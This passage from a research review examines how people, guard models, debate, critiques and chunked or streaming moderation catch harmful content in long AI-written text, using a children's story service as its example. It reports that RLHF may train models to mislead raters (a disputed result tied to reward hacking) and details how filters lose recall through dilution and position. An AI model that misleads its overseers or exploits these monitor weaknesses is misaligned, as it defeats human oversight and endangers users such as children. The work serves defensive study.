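Breast screening shows that people can do well with rare targets. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez also reviews, standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Its sensitivity was 73.8%, counting cancers that came to light between screening rounds as missed. With AI support, sensitivity was 80.5% and the reading workload was 44% lower. However, radiologists train for years to recognise one disease and eventually learn which cancers they missed, whereas the story editors look for any way a text might harm a child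 and may never hear about the harmful texts they missed.

Only automation bias, of these three effects, has been tested in controlled experiments with advice from a language model, and that advice was about short medical cases. The evidence from Oliveira and colleagues on attention is indirect. Any figure for how tiredness or rarity affects the review of a 2,000-word story is extrapolated from other tasks.

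### Models trained on reviewers' approval

The experiments so far use fixed text, but developers also train models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters approve a wrong answer because it sounds right, the training rewards the model for giving it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes errors harder for people to spot. Raters had a time limit of 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. The outputs were either computer programs (the APPS task) or answers to questions about long passages (QuALITY). RLHF made the models better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on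 APPS. The researchers call this a rise in the false-positive rate because they count an accepted answer as a positive. For a reviewer looking for faults, it is a fall in recall.

The time limit matters a lot for the long-passage task because QuALITY's passages typically run to several thousand words, and a person reading 250 words a minute gets through 2,500 in ten minutes. Many raters would therefore have had to skim or search the passage to check an answer. Reviewers with a daily quota face similar time pressure. But the experiment didn't test whether people can find a fault inside long model output, because people had written the long passages and the raters judged the model's answers to questions about them.

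The result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what the scores are meant to reward. When they corrected the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The percentages are therefore a poor basis for predicting how a current model would affect reviewers. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general idea that training a model on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people.

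A weaker version of the concern applies even if the model becomes no more persuasive. Suppose half of the model's bad stories are obviously bad and half are subtly bad, and raters notice 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Out of 100 bad stories, they catch 55. If training then removes those same shares, 5 obvious and 40 subtle stories remain. The same raters would catch 12 or 13 of these 45, a recall of 28%. The children are better off, because 32 or 33 bad stories escape notice instead of 45. But the company can't keep using the 55% recall it measured before training.

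### What the public says about checking

Many services have no reviewer except the user. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked those who knew of generative AI whether they check its results, and got 890 usable open-ended answers. Of these respondents, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

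People may overstate how often they check, and those who do check may still miss faults. Suppose three-quarters of users checked a given text and were as good at it as the physicians, who caught a third of the faulty drafts. Users would still miss three out of four faults. The comparison is rough, because a user can spend an hour on one important answer while a physician has a full inbox. But the physicians had medical training, and reviewing the drafts was their task.

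How people decide what to check is also a problem. Eleven percent of respondents said they check a result if it looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues note that this fails when the only errors are hard to detect. The ketoacidosis reply would look fine to a worried parent who had never heard of the condition. Some respondents had stopped checking once they came to trust the results, which resembles what happened to the radiologists after ten correct suggestions.

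Most of these habits don't apply to a bedtime story. The most common method people described, mentioned by 25%, was to compare the answer with other sources, such as a search engine. But a parent can't look up whether a new story about a hedgehog is suitable. Some people also said they don't check because they use AI for entertainment and don't take it seriously, and a parent might well see a bedtime story the same way.

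### How researchers use human judgement

Papers that report human evaluations of long AI output often omit details that readers need to judge the results. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They read 284 in full, all from 2024 and 2025, and scored each on 20 reporting details, such as the instructions given to the evaluators. They defined long-form text as free-form writing other than translation and code, with no minimum length, so some of the texts may be short chatbot replies.

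The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief. About half the papers included the guidelines their evaluators followed, 46% reported how much the evaluators agreed, and 6% described filtering out poor-quality ratings. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three evaluators and 170 samples.

None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If a study compares 170 texts from each of two models, and around half the texts are acceptable, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 15 percentage points or more. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures of how uncertain their results were.

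A sample of 170 is even less useful for detecting rare harm. By the rule of three, even evaluators who read all 170 texts perfectly and found no faults could conclude only that the fault rate was below about 1 in 57. This limit would matter if a company cited the study as evidence of safety, though it may not matter to a researcher comparing how coherently models write stories.

Mei and colleagues also found it hard to get consistent answers from people reading long documents. Three contributors trained for three weeks, and the researchers then compared their answers on five papers with an agreed set. On the yes-or-no questions, the contributors matched the agreed answers 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.51. Most of these questions asked only whether a paper reported something, which is easier to judge than whether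 a story suits a grieving six-year-old.

The share of research on long text that includes human evaluation is also falling. Mei and colleagues, who used language models to classify the papers, counted human evaluation in 573 of 871 papers on long-form generation in 2024 (66%) and 872 of 2,018 in 2025 (43%). Half of the papers they read in full used LLM judges.

Researchers often test AI judges by comparing their scores with human ones, so a careless human evaluation can make a judge look better or worse than it is. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which people and an AI system extracted measures of hospital quality from records. The AI was right in nearly half of their disagreements.

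## Experiments on dividing the text and helping the reviewer

Reviewers who read AI-written text without help miss many of its faults. A company can give them smaller pieces to judge, have a model summarise the text or argue about it, or have a model review it first. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly for grading summaries and answers. Giving more of the work to a model leaves reviewers with less to read but makes them more dependent on the model to point out faults.

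### Judging one clause at a time

Krishna and colleagues tested whether people agree more about a long summary when they judge it in small pieces. They used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers, averaging a little over 200 words. Some annotators rated how faithful a whole summary was to its source. Others got the same summaries split into short pieces, mostly clauses, and marked each piece as supported by the source or not. Their score for a summary was the share of pieces they marked as supported.

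On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for scores built from pieces. For story summaries alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8, but the whole-summary ratings of stories came from an earlier project, so differences between the annotators may explain part of that gap. Closer agreement also doesn't prove that people caught more errors, since three annotators can all miss the same one.

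To see whether annotators could do less work, Krishna and colleagues recalculated the scores from a random half of each summary's pieces. The new ranking of summaries correlated with the full ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, so about nine in ten pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%.

Judging half the pieces is good enough for comparing two models, but not for approving a particular text. Half the pieces gave nearly the same ranking because the summaries contained plenty of errors, and Krishna and colleagues warn that the method may not work on summaries with very few errors. If a page of discharge advice has one wrong dose, an editor who judges a random half of the clauses has a 50% chance of never seeing it.

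People can be very accurate when they know where to look. In another part of the project, the researchers put a wrong name or a negation into 50 clauses and mixed these with 50 correct ones. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, far better than the physicians did with drafted replies. But half the clauses were wrong, and the annotators could look up each one in the source. They also took a median of 41 seconds per clause. Checking 2,000 words of discharge advice against a patient's record would take over two hours at roughly ten words a clause, compared with about ten minutes for reading it. An editor couldn't check a new bedtime story this way, because it has no source.

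Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source made almost no difference. With highlights from the best algorithm the researchers could find, accuracy was 92% and the median time rose to 48 seconds. With highlights the researchers chose by hand, accuracy was also 92% and the median time was 40 seconds. These highlights saved time only on the first few clauses, before the annotators knew the source well. Almost all the annotators said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

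### Showing the evidence first

An interface can also change the order in which a reviewer sees things. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) designed one for food scientists who question a chatbot connected to a database of research findings. They first watched five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. The students tended to read the answer and then search the tables for support. One student accepted answers that "looked generic enough".

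VArify shows a summary of the evidence first, and shows the answer only after the user ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed the summary. The user can then follow links to the underlying findings and to sentences from the original papers. Six people with food-science experience tried it, and some found mistakes. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, and discovered that the source described injecting it into the fruit as an experimental treatment.

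The extra step also caused problems. Two of the six sometimes overlooked the tick box, and one of them also found the delay confusing. The study had no comparison group, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that their design improves checking. They also note that a model writes the evidence summary, so users might trust the summary too readily instead of the answer.

A similar design could have physicians read the parent's message and give a likely diagnosis before seeing the drafted reply. This might have helped with the ketoacidosis draft, but only if the physician had thought of ketoacidosis. It would take extra time on every message, including the many with good drafts.

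### Reviewing summaries instead of the text

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, using feedback from people who hadn't read them. The method builds a tree of summaries:

1. Software cuts the book into about 200 chunks of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarises each chunk, with earlier summaries as context.
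3. The model summarises these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, then summarises the results, and so on until one summary of the book remains.
4. For a sample of the tasks in the tree, people write a summary themselves or pick the better of two, and the researchers train the model on what they wrote or chose.

A person took over 12 hours to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it, in total over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. The time saved comes from checking only a sample of the tasks. Reading the text for one chunk took a person about 2.5 minutes, so reading all 200 chunks would take more than eight hours. Checking every step for one book would therefore save little or no time over reading it.

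People judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so an omission near the bottom could go unnoticed higher up. Suppose the hedgehog's story runs through a 70,000-word book. One chunk says that he hurt his paw on purpose, but its summary says only that he hurt his paw. A person who compares the two can catch this. If nobody checks that chunk, the person at the next level sees its summary among a dozen others, without the original text. They approve a new summary that says the hedgehog got hurt again and his friends came to help, because it matches everything they can see. Nobody at a higher level can notice the omission either, however carefully they read.

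Wu and colleagues describe several faults of this kind. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, which could have been omitted at any level. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this means a dance, but the model had only the nearby text and described it as a marriage proposal. The researchers also warn that themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, can be lost when each detail is too minor for a chapter summary. The lesson of the hedgehog story could be lost in the same way.

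Errors added up across the steps, so summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. On average, they were much worse than summaries written by people. Letting people look back at the original text might have helped. Wu and colleagues considered this but decided against it, partly because their model could take in only 2,048 tokens and partly because it would have made the task harder for people. Current models can take in a whole book at once, but it still takes people just as long to read one.

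For a 2,000-word story, one summary might be enough. Each step in the tree generally shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, which would reduce a story to 200 to 400 words. The story service's editors could then read summaries of all 10,000 daily stories in 133 to 267 hours, instead of 1,333 hours for the full texts. A summary might make the problem in the hedgehog story easier to see, because the two injuries would be only a sentence or two apart, but it would have to include the fact that the second injury was deliberate. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether summaries help people find harmful content.

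A company can use the same kind of tree to choose which conversations people read, through hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each conversation and then summarises many of those summaries together. Reviewers open the original records only if a summary looks worrying. Anthropic described a system like this in 2025 for monitoring how people used Claude to operate computers. The method can reveal a pattern that looks harmless in any one conversation, such as a child asking about skipping a meal once a week for two months. Reviewers also read fewer private messages. But if the model first summarises "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" as "the child is tired", reviewers have no reason to open that conversation, so the company would still need people to read some conversations with harmless-looking summaries.

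### Critiques written by a model

A model can also point out possible faults while the reviewer keeps the full text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, and the summaries were no longer than a paragraph. People listed as many faults in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could copy them into their list.

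Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted and tried to make hard to detect. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people with critiques found it 45% of the time. Critiques also raised the share of model-written summaries in which people reported at least one fault, from 54% to 78%. They made little difference to how long people took.

People might have copied the model's suggestions without checking them. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, much as many of the physicians sent faulty drafts unchanged. To test this, the researchers asked the people who had planted the flaws to judge whether each reported fault was real. These judges accepted 71% of the faults reported with the model's help and 73% of those reported without it, so the longer lists contained more real faults and only a slightly larger share of false ones.

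Even with help, people missed 55% of the planted flaws. They found more of the serious faults than they did without help, but most of the additional faults they reported were minor, usually something the summary had left out. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of texts with annotated errors, argues that tasks such as summarising one aspect of a long text may not represent the hard problems that people will need to oversee.

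A model may also detect a fault without being able to explain it. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In one, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote down a fault in each answer, and a person judged whether it was valid and how severe it was. Choosing by score gave better answers, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A company that uses critiques should therefore check such a score too, because a story might get a poor score even when the model's critiques of it are trivial.

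The model in this experiment is now very old, and current ones probably write better critiques but may also make subtler mistakes. On the summaries, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own answers improved faster. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect this trend to continue.

One critique might be enough to expose the problem in the hedgehog story. If a model wrote that the hedgehog wins friends by hurting himself on purpose, an editor could find the two scenes and confirm it within a minute. But a model that has to criticise every story will also criticise the 9,990 good ones, so editors may stop reading its critiques.

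### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The judges couldn't read the stories and had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to each question.

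The two debaters, who had read the story, argued for three rounds, and the judge then read a transcript of up to 900 words. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. Other judges had only one adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
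|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories got 89% of such questions right. The human judges did about as well after reading a transcript less than a fifth as long as the story. The judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

The judges had a good sense of when they might be wrong. In debates without such questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases and got 94% of those right. A review team could accept the confident verdicts and have someone read the full text in the other 35% of cases. If those readers made no mistakes, the share of wrong decisions would fall from about 12% to about 4%.

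When models acted as judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but a more persuasive single adviser led to less accurate ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews such results and explains that judges agree more often with a stronger adviser, so they do worse when it argues for the wrong answer. An editor who gets a well-written note from one model recommending a story is in a similar position. The paper also describes an experiment with double consultancy, a simpler alternative to debate in which two advisers make their cases separately. It did better than the other alternatives tested, so some of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides.

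The result depends on checked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. Quotations also can't show that something is missing from a text, so a debate about the ketoacidosis reply would need evidence from outside the reply, such as a medical guideline.

Even if editors at the story service judged debates about its stories with 88% accuracy on good and bad stories alike, they would reject about 1,200 good stories a day while stopping about nine of the ten bad ones.

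Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they still got more than four in ten questions wrong. With a single adviser, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4% after debate, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is no evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit carried over.

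In that paper, weaker AI judges didn't correct their judgements. This matters to a company that wants to replace its human judges with a cheap model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion, but it tests a narrower use, in which a weaker model grades a stronger model's answers to provide a training signal. It also cites a study that used four games to compare ways for one AI system to oversee another. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

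### Rubrics that a model applies

With a rubric, people list what a good answer should and shouldn't contain before the model writes anything, and another model checks each answer against the list. For example, HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Meeting a criterion adds or subtracts points. A reply to a worried parent might gain points for recommending emergency care and lose points for a wrong dose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and the points determine its score.

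OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' on some of the criteria. The model's macro F1, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.71, roughly the same as between two physicians. This suggests that a model can apply physicians' criteria about as consistently as physicians do, but it doesn't show that the criteria cover every danger.

Like any LLM judge, GPT-4.1 assesses only what its instructions mention, so a fixed rubric can't catch a fault that its writers didn't anticipate. After a complaint about the hedgehog story, the company could add a criterion about stories that reward self-harm, and the model might well catch the next one. But it would still miss a story that teaches a child to keep an adult's secret, unless somebody had written a criterion for that too.

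HealthBench reduces this problem by having physicians write criteria for particular conversations. The story service can't do this, because every request is new and the story is due within minutes. It would have to use a general rubric or have a model write one for each request, and a model could miss the same danger in both the story and the rubric. Adding up points also lets good features make up for a bad one. A story might score nine out of ten but fail the only criterion that matters, so a children's service should block any story that fails certain criteria, whatever its total.

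### Models as reviewers

A company could also give a model the whole text and ask for a review. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested this with 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Alharbi added 145 errors to 55 of the papers and checked that a reader could detect each one from the paper itself. For example, an abstract might claim a larger improvement than the results showed.

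The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, neither of which is a current model. The training data of both ended before September 2025, and Pixtral-Large's version number, 2411, indicates November 2024. They found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures. If a model caught the higher share of the story service's ten daily bad stories, about eight would still reach children.

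The models did best on errors that a reader can often spot in one sentence. With the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large found around 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant when the number beside it showed otherwise. It found 36% of contradictory numbers from the text alone, and 20% when it also had the figures. Qwen2.5-VL found almost none. Neither model found any reversed trends, such as a reported fall in accuracy when the tables showed a rise. To find those, a reviewer has to compare separate parts of the text, as with the hedgehog story.

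The scores were even less useful than the comments. On average, human reviewers gave clear rejections 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models, given only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10. A company that delivered every story with a score above 6 might deliver almost all of them. Half of the text-only reviews also described figures the models hadn't received, so a detailed comment doesn't prove that the model examined what it describes.

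Alharbi didn't ask people to look for the same errors, so the study can't show whether they would have found more. Pixtral-Large also judged which errors the reviews had caught, although a human check of 63 of its decisions showed 92.1% agreement. Current models may do much better. The errors and testing software are public, so a company can use them to test a newer model, but future models may have seen the errors in training. For bedtime stories, the company would need a private test set with planted faults like the hedgehog's. It should report recall separately for faults that fit in one sentence and faults that depend on two distant passages, because a combined figure could hide a recall of zero on the second kind.

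## Tests of automatic filters on long text

In the calculations for the story service, one filter caught 90% of bad stories before editors read them and another caught 25%. The recall of guard models tested on long text spans that whole range, and for some it is far below 25%. Recall depends on the model and on how much harmless text surrounds the harmful part.

### How a guard model reaches a label

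Most guard models are language models with further training. The service gives the guard a list of forbidden content, the user's request and the text to check. The guard then predicts the next word, which is its verdict. To do this, it gives every possible word a score. The margin is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", and the guard flags the text if the margin is positive. For example, if "unsafe" scores 2.1 and "safe" scores 0.4, the margin is 1.7 and the guard flags the text.

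Some guards write out their reasoning before giving the label. Others have a third label, "controversial", which a service can treat as unsafe (a strict setting) or as safe (a loose one). The list of forbidden content also varies. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that looks for 16 categories of risk and compares it with ShieldGemma, which looks for four: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, each service writes its own policy. The story company could give that model a rule against stories that reward self-harm, whereas ShieldGemma would flag the hedgehog story only if it classified the plot as dangerous content.

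### Recall on longer texts

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how well guard models perform as a text gets longer. They took short samples labelled safe or unsafe from 17 existing tests of guard models and placed each one in harmless text from English Wikipedia. They had first removed any Wikipedia text that at least one of several guard models flagged. The resulting texts ran from about 250 to about 32,000 words, with the sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The researchers tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations.

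Average recall fell from 76% in the shortest texts to 25% in the longest. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest guards. Its last row is a plain average of the 15 configurations, so it differs slightly from the 76% and 25% given here.

| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
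| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 61% | 44% | 23% |

A 2,000-word bedtime story falls between the second and third columns. If the service's ten daily bad stories resembled the test samples, an average guard would flag about five of them, and PolyGuard would flag almost nine.

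WildGuard did about as well as the best guards on the shortest texts but lost nearly all its recall on longer ones, so a company that picked its filter from scores on short text could choose one that works very badly on long text. The weak guards failed in different ways. ShieldGemma labelled all of the longest texts safe. WildGuard gave no readable label for about 40% of them, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong answers. A story service could send any story without a readable label to an editor, which would make this failure less dangerous than a wrong "safe" label.

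High recall came with many false alarms. gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless samples at every text length. At that rate it would flag about 2,000 harmless stories a day, which would take the editors 266 hours to read. The rate on ordinary bedtime stories is probably lower, because some of the harmless samples are innocent test questions that deliberately include alarming words.

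### Why harmless text hides a harmful passage

A guard might miss harmful content in a longer text because of the length itself or because the harmful passage makes up less of the text. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts in which they repeated the harmful sample until it filled the whole length. Recall on these fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a drop of 51 percentage points in the Wikipedia texts. Length alone therefore lowers recall, but dilution lowers it much more. In the Wikipedia texts, recall on samples of model-written answers was 84% when the harmful sample made up at least half of the text and 34% when it made up less than 0.5%.

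The cause seems to be how a language model's attention heads work. These components pick out relevant earlier words, and each divides a fixed amount of attention among all the words in the input when the model predicts the verdict. If a harmful passage has 100 words and each gets ten times as much attention as a harmless word, the passage gets 87% of the attention in a 250-word text (1,000 parts out of 1,150), 34% in a 2,000-word story, and 3% in a 32,000-word text.

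Attention to the harmful sample fell less than this in the six real guards that Chen and colleagues examined. It dropped by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest texts to the longest, and the margin between "unsafe" and "safe" shrank in all six. When copies of the harmful sample filled the text, attention to them did not fall, and most of the margins held steady or grew slightly.

The researchers also hid everything except the harmful sample from the guards, which raised recall on texts of about 8,000 words or more from 48% to 70%. When they hid the sample and left the same amount of filler visible, the guards still flagged 24% of the texts. This suggests that some of the recall on long texts comes from false alarms on texts that happen to be harmful. In another experiment, they increased the attention that a few specialised heads gave to the harmful sample, which raised recall by up to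 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention clearly contributes to the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the recall lost on long texts, so this experiment alone can't show that attention accounts for most of that loss.

Dilution also lowered the guards' recall when the filler was real chatbot conversations instead of encyclopedia text. The average recall of the six guards fell from 69% at 250 words to 44% at 2,000 and 27% at 32,000. A child who chats for an hour could easily produce a conversation in that range.

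### Where the harm is and how plain it is

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, separately varied the position, share and explicitness of the harmful content. They tested small versions (7 or 8 billion parameters) of three general-purpose models, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, rather than guards. They drew sentences at random from collections of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, numbered them, and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. Most texts were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and they repeated each setting 128 times.

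Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered recall, as in LongGuard. Harmful sentences were easier to find when they made up a larger share of the text. But when half the sentences were harmful, the models also tended to flag more of the harmless ones. They best balanced finding harmful sentences with leaving harmless ones unflagged when the harmful share was about a quarter. A children's story with one bad passage in twenty has a harmful share of 5%, the lowest in the main tests.

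The models often flagged close to the right number of harmful sentences, but they flagged the wrong ones. If the story company used such a model to highlight suspicious sentences, an editor could check the highlights, see nothing wrong and approve a story with a harmful sentence two paragraphs further down.

In both studies, detection depended on where the harmful text appeared. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models generally caught the most harmful sentences when they were at the beginning and the fewest when they were at the end, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle on two of the three collections. Chen and colleagues found that recall on model-written text was highest when the harmful sample came first, and about as low at the end as in the middle. But for harmful requests from users, guards did well at both ends, except in the longest texts. The result for model-written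 text matters for the story service because a story's lesson often comes in the last few paragraphs.

All three models found explicit harm more easily than implicit harm. Even when given one sentence at a time, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of implicitly offensive ones. An explicit sentence usually contains an insult or a slur, while an implicit one requires the model to work out what the writer means. Harm in a bedtime story is much more likely to be implicit, since a model that writes for children rarely uses slurs.

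### Harm in coherent text

Neither study used coherent stories. A passage about making a weapon could be easier to find in an encyclopedia article about a river because it stands out. Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge that their random sentences may have made the task easier, because the models didn't have to follow a narrative. However, related text may instead make harmful content easier to detect. When Chen and colleagues chose Wikipedia text on a topic similar to the harmful sample, recall was about 2 to 4 points higher than with random text. They suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risk.

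The bigger limitation of both studies is that every harmful passage was harmful when read alone, which let the researchers label it before adding the filler. The hedgehog story contains no such passage, so even PolyGuard's 87% to 89% doesn't show how many stories of this kind it would catch.

Kasundra and colleagues used text that was closer to natural writing. They collected 282 documents of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports, message threads and long conversations, and worked harmful content into about half of them while trying to keep each document coherent. AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it raised almost no false alarms but caught only 78% of the harmful ones.

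AprielGuard's result is far better than most of those in LongGuard, possibly in part because its training included texts of up to 32,000 tokens. But its developers built the test and ran no other guard on it, so the harmful content may have been easy to find. The test also included only about 140 harmful documents, and these were workplace documents rather than texts for children.

### Checking a text in pieces

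If dilution is the main problem, cutting the text into pieces (chunking) should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with pieces of 64 to 512 words. The guard checked each piece separately, and the whole text counted as unsafe if any piece did. They scored the results with F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. For six guards on 2,000-word texts, the average F1 rose from 67 to 80 with 128-word pieces. On the longest texts, it rose from 40 to 78 with 256-word pieces. Chunking did not improve F1 on texts of about 250 words, where the sample was barely diluted.

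They then combined this with a check of the whole text. The guard first read everything, and the software cut the text into pieces, sized to suit its length, only if the guard found nothing. Based on the reported F1 and precision, average recall across all lengths rose from roughly 54% to 84%, while the false-positive rate rose from 17% to 29%. One of Nvidia's Nemotron guards improved by 40 points on average over five sets of tests, while PolyGuard, which had lost little to dilution, didn't improve. Compared with a single check, the guards processed about twice as many tokens for 1,000-word texts and three times as many for the longest.

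Checking a story in pieces causes more false alarms because the guard can wrongly flag any one of them. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless 20-piece stories (1 − 0.99²⁰). The story service would hold back about 1,800 good stories a day, which would take 243 hours to read, compared with 28 hours for the filters in the earlier calculations. To keep the false alarm rate for whole stories at 2%, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in a thousand.

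In practice, false alarms cluster. A story about a wolf may set off the guard five times, but the editors still review it only once, so the true figure should be somewhat lower than 18%. Measurements still show the false-positive rate rising with length, as the calculation does. Using 64-word pieces, Chen and colleagues found a rate of 22% for texts of four pieces and 75% for texts of 512 pieces, even though guards had already screened the filler.

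The editors could save time by reading only the flagged passages, about 2,000 of 100 words each, which would take about 13 hours. But some passages can't be judged without the surrounding text. If a passage says that a fox "lay very still and didn't answer", the editor has to read the next page to learn whether he is dead or playing hide-and-seek.

Cutting a text into pieces can also split a harmful passage between two of them. Suppose one piece ends with "The blue bottle under the sink smelled of lemons" and the next begins with "Pip drank it all and felt brave". Each sentence looks innocent alone, but a child who reads both could conclude that drinking cleaning fluid makes you brave. If the pieces overlap, so that each 100-word piece starts 50 words after the previous one, any passage of up to 50 words appears whole in at least one piece. A 2,000-word story then has 39 pieces instead of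 20, and if errors are independent, the share of good stories flagged rises from 18% to 32%. The real increase would be smaller because neighbouring pieces share half their words.

Overlap only helps with passages shorter than the overlap. If the hedgehog's two injuries are 1,200 words apart, the pieces must overlap by more than 1,200 words to guarantee that one contains both. A piece that long is most of the story, so dilution is a problem again. A guard given both scenes would still have to detect what the second one teaches. A service that relies on chunking therefore needs another check for plots, such as an editor or a model instructed to read the whole story and assess what it teaches.

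### Checking a text while the model writes it

Streaming moderation was developed for chatbots, which show a reply as the model writes it. In a simple version that checks whole sentences, the process has four steps:

1. The model writes a sentence into a buffer that the reader can't see.
2. The guard reads the request and everything written so far. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer.
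3. If the guard finds nothing wrong, the app shows the reader the sentence it has checked, and the process continues from step 2.
4. If the guard flags the text, the app stops the model and discards the sentences that the reader hasn't seen.

Suppose the model takes 0.3 seconds to write a sentence and the guard takes 0.2 seconds to check it. The reader waits half a second for the first sentence and notices no delay after that, because each check finishes before the next sentence is ready. If the guard took 0.5 seconds, sentences would arrive every half second, which is still much faster than a parent can read aloud.

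In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to work this way. Their training data included unfinished answers, with extra examples from around the point where an answer turned harmful. On five sets of test answers, the guard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences. It wrongly stopped 7.41% of harmless answers at some point.

Other designs check every token. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor that scores each token as it appears and stops the answer after a set number of harmful ones, four in the main test. They labelled every word in the training texts using a crude rule that marked words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful in any harmful sentence. The largest version still caught 97% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped only about 2% of harmless ones.

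| | Token labels, Li and colleagues | Sentence checks, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Caught 97% of harmful answers | Caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences |
| Harmless answers stopped | About 2% | 7.41% |
| Delay for the reader | None by design, because the monitor runs alongside the display | The time to write and check the first sentence |
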